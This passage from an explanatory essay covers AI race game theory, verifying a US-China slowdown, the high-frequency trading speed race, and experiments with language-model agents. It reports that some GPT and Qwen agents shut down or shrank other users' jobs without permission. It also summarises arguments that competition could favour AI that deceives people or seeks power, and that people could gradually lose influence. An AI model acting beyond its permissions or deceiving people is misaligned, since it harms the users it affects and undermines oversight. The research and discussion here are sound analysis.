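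The treaty's record is open to dispute, because alliances also reduced the need for nuclear weapons, and some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from the Washington Free Beacon, argues that the treaty failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and that a similar one would not control AI.

American AI policy is moving away from such a deal. Stafford and Trager count relaxing export controls as a way of sharing technology, but the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026. A wider gap might persuade China to drop out if AI's everyday benefits were small. If those benefits are large enough to keep China in the race anyway, a wider gap only makes the United States less willing to offer a deal. Nobody has worked out how many of the model's discoveries a lead of three or nine months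 represents.

### If the two states disagree about the danger

In most of the models, both states see the same risk. Suppose instead that the United States puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and China puts it at 5 percent, with the same payoffs as before. China expects to gain 50 by building alone, so it builds whatever the United States does. The United States then does best to build too, although it expects a payoff of −180. The race therefore returns even if only one state is optimistic, and better inspections would only confirm that China was building.

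In this situation, evidence that changed Chinese views of the danger would do more good than inspectors. The August post notes that Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. But company executives do not speak for either government. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. At that level of risk, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma if a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were 99 times as bad, a state that put the risk at 5 percent should hold back if it thought there was at least a 19 percent chance that its rival would too.

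States may also disagree about whose AI would be safer. Suppose each puts the risk of disaster at 20 percent from its own AI and 30 percent from its rival's. Each must now be 55 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, instead of 44 percent, because letting the rival win seems more dangerous. Tan calls this extra reason to race the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the leaders who most fear a catastrophe may be the most eager to build the AI first. An accident that frightened both sides could then speed up the race if each blamed the other's carelessness.

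Knowledge-sharing also depends on shared beliefs. In Stafford and Trager's model, the states agree on how likely the next discovery is to be transformative. A laggard that secretly expected a breakthrough soon would have more to gain by hiding its research, and one that thought accidents unlikely would worry less about suffering one.

### What each side would have to verify

An agreement to slow down AI would be much harder to check than the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which left fallout in other countries. Governments could look for large data centres and monitor their chips. They would have more trouble detecting a better training method or finding out what a company was doing with computers it already had.

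In the stag hunt, inspections don't have to be perfect, because they only need to make each side confident enough in the other to accept the risk it sees in cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that discovers cheating must also be able to respond in time, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper do.

That response becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, because a state that expects the race to end soon has little reason to fear later punishment. Abraham and colleagues found, in a version of their model with repeated choices, that restraint was easier to sustain when AGI was unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brought large benefits in the meantime.

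Tan finds a similar problem with monitoring. Early in a race, monitoring can reassure the leader that its rival is years from being able to deploy. But near the end, a laggard that learns from monitoring that it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system at once. He therefore wants prize-sharing as well as monitoring.

Knowledge-sharing deals can still work when the two sides have less information about each other. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the leader could not see whether the laggard was doing research, and another in which the laggard could not see what the leader had discovered. Deals still worked in some cases. In the second version, the leader handed over technology on a fixed timetable, so the laggard could at least check that each delivery arrived. Stafford and Trager also thought large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that outsiders would probably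 notice.

Under one plan from July 2026, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The two governments have not yet shown that they can verify a narrower agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither has explained how their November agreement will work. Outside observers may be unable to distinguish a strike that an officer approved in a second from one that a machine launched by itself.

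## When the competitors are machines: trading algorithms and AI agents

People handled the large majority of stock trades until the 1990s and early 2000s. Computers now handle almost all of them in the major markets, and the fastest firms compete over millionths of a second. Exchanges log every message these firms send, so economists can measure the cost of this race much more precisely than the cost of the race to build AI.

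### How an out-of-date price becomes a prize

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose one offers to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. Then the price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can tell that the share is now worth £10.05. Until the market maker cancels its old offer to sell, anyone who buys at £10.01 gains 4 pence a share at its expense.

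The market maker rushes to cancel while other fast firms rush to buy. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one has to come first even if all the firms saw the news at the same time and have identical equipment. If ten firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, one of the other nine will get there first 90 percent of the time.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the race for speed on the design of exchanges, which gives every firm a reason to pay to be faster, however fast they all are already. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable that cost $300 million in 2010. Microwave links had made that cable obsolete by the time of an early draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

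The winner's gain is almost entirely business stealing. Another firm would have corrected the price a moment later, so the public gets almost nothing from a correction a few microseconds sooner. Market makers also widen the spread to recover their losses, so ordinary investors pay part of the cost of the race without taking part in it.

### Measuring races that last microseconds

Ordinary market data omit firms that try to trade but arrive too late, because a failed order changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include these failed orders. The study covers 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

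They counted a race whenever at least two traders tried to accept or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. To value the prize, they compared the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in the average share among the 100 largest companies | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
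| Share of those companies' trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average value of winning | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Yearly prize in UK shares | About £60 million |
| Yearly prize in shares worldwide | About $5 billion |

About 4 percent of the time, the winning message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

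Spread over all trading, the prize costs investors about 42 pence on a £10,000 trade, and Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households need not worry about it. But they estimate that ending the races would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17 percent, a saving that matters to a large pension fund.

The worldwide figure is rougher than the British one because it applies nine weeks of London data to countries whose markets work differently. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how strictly the researchers define a race, and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also measures the prize, not what firms spend trying to win it. In the simple spending model used for the halibut fleet, six equal firms would spend five-sixths of the prize, or about $4 billion a year. Real firms are not equal, so actual spending could be quite different.

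Electronic markets have on the whole made trading cheaper, so none of this is an argument for going back to human traders. But most of that improvement came before firms began competing over microseconds.

### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. In the example, the market maker would almost always have time to withdraw its £10.01 offer. A rival that is 5 microseconds faster could buy at that offer only if the news arrived in a 5-microsecond window just before the batch closed, which is 1/20,000 of a tenth of a second. Even then, if several rivals were in time, they would have to outbid one another, and the price would rise towards £10.05.

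Batching resolves the "prisoner's dilemma" of continuous trading, Budish wrote, as quoted by Markets Media. Like the halibut quotas, batching removes the reward for speed, but it is simpler because nobody has to decide in advance who gets what.

Yet almost every exchange still uses continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, the last large one to rely on batch auctions, ended its five-second auctions in March 2020. It said continuous trading would be more efficient and give investors more information before they traded (Taipei Times, 2020). Citadel Securities argues in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) that such a switch increases trading, narrows spreads and steadies prices. As a trading firm, it has a financial interest in the question, but these would be real benefits.

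The evidence from Taiwan supports only some of them. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the shares of 100 large Taiwanese companies with Korean shares, partly to allow for the start of the pandemic. Under continuous trading, market makers lost more to traders who exploited their out-of-date prices, and investors' trading costs rose overall. Other parts of the cost fell, by enough to cancel the increase for the least-traded shares. Prices became more accurate by some measures and less accurate by others.

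Trading volume did increase, and exchanges earn more when people trade more. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why exchanges prefer the continuous design. An exchange that switched to batch auctions alone might also lose business to its rivals, so a change may require a rule that covers all exchanges. But Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, suggests that researchers may be missing some practical reason why batch auctions have not become common, and calls for careful market experiments. Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as long as the ones Budish and colleagues suggested, so the switch was not a direct test of their proposal.

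### Language models in an AI race

Trading algorithms have narrow tasks. An AI agent built on a language model gets its goals in ordinary words and has much more freedom in how it pursues them, so its behaviour in a race is harder to predict.

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people, in which unsafe moves are faster but risk a setback. Each round also pays a small amount:

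| Player's move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, or the players split it if they tie. A player who wins or ties can then lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

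Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Each player ends with 59 if both are always safe, but can expect 6.8 if both are always unsafe. A player who makes a single unsafe move against an always-safe rival can expect 99, because that move wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Each player is therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than the other, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

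Over the first five rounds, the players differed widely:

| Player | Share of moves that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe moves nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Gemini-3-Flash's share of unsafe moves fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's hardly changed.

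GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it did not play like a person. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied more among themselves, showing all eleven common patterns of play that Pham and colleagues found, whereas Claude Opus 5 showed only two. If many companies let the same model make their decisions, they might lose some of the variety that makes them unlikely to all take the same risk at once.

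The share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when a short description of the company's executive was changed from the most cautious attitude to the boldest. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk had not predicted how they played. A company's instructions may therefore matter more than its choice of model, and a company that feared falling behind could instruct its agents to take more risks.

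It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The models in the comparison may have done better, and newer models may play differently. As in the human version, players who take the risk endanger only themselves.

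### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

People increasingly send AI agents to use things that other people's agents also need. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of doing this. Either each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send each other messages, or a single coordinator served all the users. The researchers built 77 scenarios in which the users could not all get what they wanted. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

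| What the users share | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI research jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Machines that test software before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar, with facts about urgent patients spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

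In a fourth setting, agents placed group food orders and travel bookings. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents. The other models also did worse with separate agents in most comparisons.

Some of the harm looked like an ordinary negative externality. In the scenario with a shared research budget, agents built on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Yet trials with such interference usually produced more total value than other trials of the same scenario, so the interference may have benefited the group despite harming individual users.

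But much of the loss had little to do with rivalry. In larger groups, most agents did nothing. Among agents built on GPT-5.6-sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but when that agent paid, it had the request in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

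Simple rules helped. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Claude Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than the coordinator's 84.3 percent. They also reran group-order trials that had failed. With Claude Opus 5, 73 percent of the reruns succeeded when the system blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when nothing was changed.

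Agents can also interfere with each other because they respond to information in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents saw the same record of an earlier success. In all 24 trials of one comparison, they all chose the same option, leaving capacity unused elsewhere. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar problem with traffic. Of 240 people, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, but no agent did. In one mixed group with many agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

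Laboratory games like these are well suited to testing remedies, because researchers can rerun the same situation with one rule changed, but they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen elsewhere. Paliskara and colleagues chose scenarios where requests would clash, and had no human teams for comparison. Their agents also could not lose customers or go bankrupt. Such losses would give the agents' owners a reason to fix the problem, or perhaps to give the agents more aggressive instructions.

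### When competitors no longer need people

In most of the cases so far, competitors depended on people, even when they harmed some. Competition served people partly because competitors could not win without them. Airlines cut fares because passengers can choose another airline. Employers have to pay enough to keep their staff, and governments that depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot ignore them completely.

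That dependence never gave people everything they might have wanted. In the United States, output per hour of work rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that a firm that used its gains to shorten the working week would lose business to rivals that expanded. But its model assumes that pay and total sales are fixed. Workers actually took much of the gain as higher pay and cheaper goods, and many may have preferred that to more free time.

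AI could weaken the dependence itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants survive, and Hendrycks argued that AI systems would have all three. Companies and armies would copy whichever systems helped them win, and over time this would favour systems that replaced people, deceived them or gained power.

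A weakness of the analogy is that people do much of the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and customers may likewise choose AI that is honest and obedient. But customers can select only for what they can see, so a system that cheats without being caught may look better than an honest one.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues gave a fuller statement in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument does not require AI to deceive anyone or seize power. People could lose influence through a series of ordinary decisions:

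1. AI does more kinds of work better or more cheaply than people, and employers who keep human staff fall behind.
2. Wages shrink as a share of all income, so businesses gain less by serving people who live on wages.
3. Governments raise more of their money from AI businesses and use AI for administration, policing and defence. They then lose less when citizens refuse to cooperate.
4. Those who gain from the change have more money and influence with which to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse.

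At each step, anyone who held back alone would lose ground to a rival. A company that kept its human managers could fall behind one that replaced them, and a country that protected human jobs could fall behind its neighbours. The race would harm people in general, including the managers and officials who made the decisions.

Most of this is still a forecast:

| People's role | What has happened | What the argument predicts |
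|---|---|---|
| Workers | Computers have replaced most of the people who once handled trades, and AI agents do some office and software work | AI does nearly all paid work more cheaply than people |
| Customers | AI agents can shop for people, who still pay | Businesses earn most of their money from other AI businesses and a small group of owners |
| Soldiers | Russia and Ukraine have rapidly expanded their use of drones, but both still need large numbers of soldiers | Governments can fight and keep order with very few people |
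| Taxpayers | Most governments still rely heavily on taxes on people's pay and spending | Taxes on AI businesses replace most of that revenue |

Trading is a useful test because machines have largely replaced human traders. This has not made the stock market work against people in general. Trading became cheaper, and the race over microseconds costs investors comparatively little. But the investors, the owners of the trading firms and the regulators are still people. The forecast is about what happens if machines take over most of these roles too.

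### Could people keep their influence anyway?

The need for customers may not stop businesses from replacing workers with AI, because other buyers could take the workers' place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town's employers pay £100 million a year in wages, and AI could do the same work for £60 million. If they all switch, the workers lose £100 million, AI companies receive £60 million and the employers' owners keep £40 million. There is still £100 million to spend, but it may be spent by AI companies buying chips and electricity, or by a few rich shareholders. Competition would turn some of the saving into lower prices, but those would help only people who still had an income.

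Former workers could get that income by owning shares in the employers and the AI companies, which would return some of the money to them as dividends. Many people already own shares through pension funds, but ownership is much less evenly spread than work. People who have only their labour to sell would need a new source of income, such as payments from a public fund that held shares for everyone.

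Such a fund, and property rights in general, depend on law. Governments could tax AI businesses and share the proceeds, forbid AI systems from owning property, or require people to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such measures themselves. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent. Most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have a good deal of political power because they vote.

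But pensioners live in countries where governments still need other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody has seen how well voting protects people when their government needs almost none of them. Competition between countries adds a difficulty, because AI businesses might move to wherever taxes are lowest. Laws that secure people's share would probably be easier to pass while governments still depend on their people.

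AI might also help people defend their interests. An AI agent that could follow proposed laws, find others with the same complaint and negotiate on their behalf would make it much easier for the scattered victims of a race to organise. Kulveit and colleagues also see promise in AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with automated rivals.

Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues suggest that giving everyone an AI agent would not be enough. Agents that each served one person often produced a poor result for the group until someone gave them a good procedure. Without such a procedure, a single coordinator usually did better, but whoever controlled it would decide whose requests came first. People would also need assurance that their agent was working for them and not for the company that sold it.
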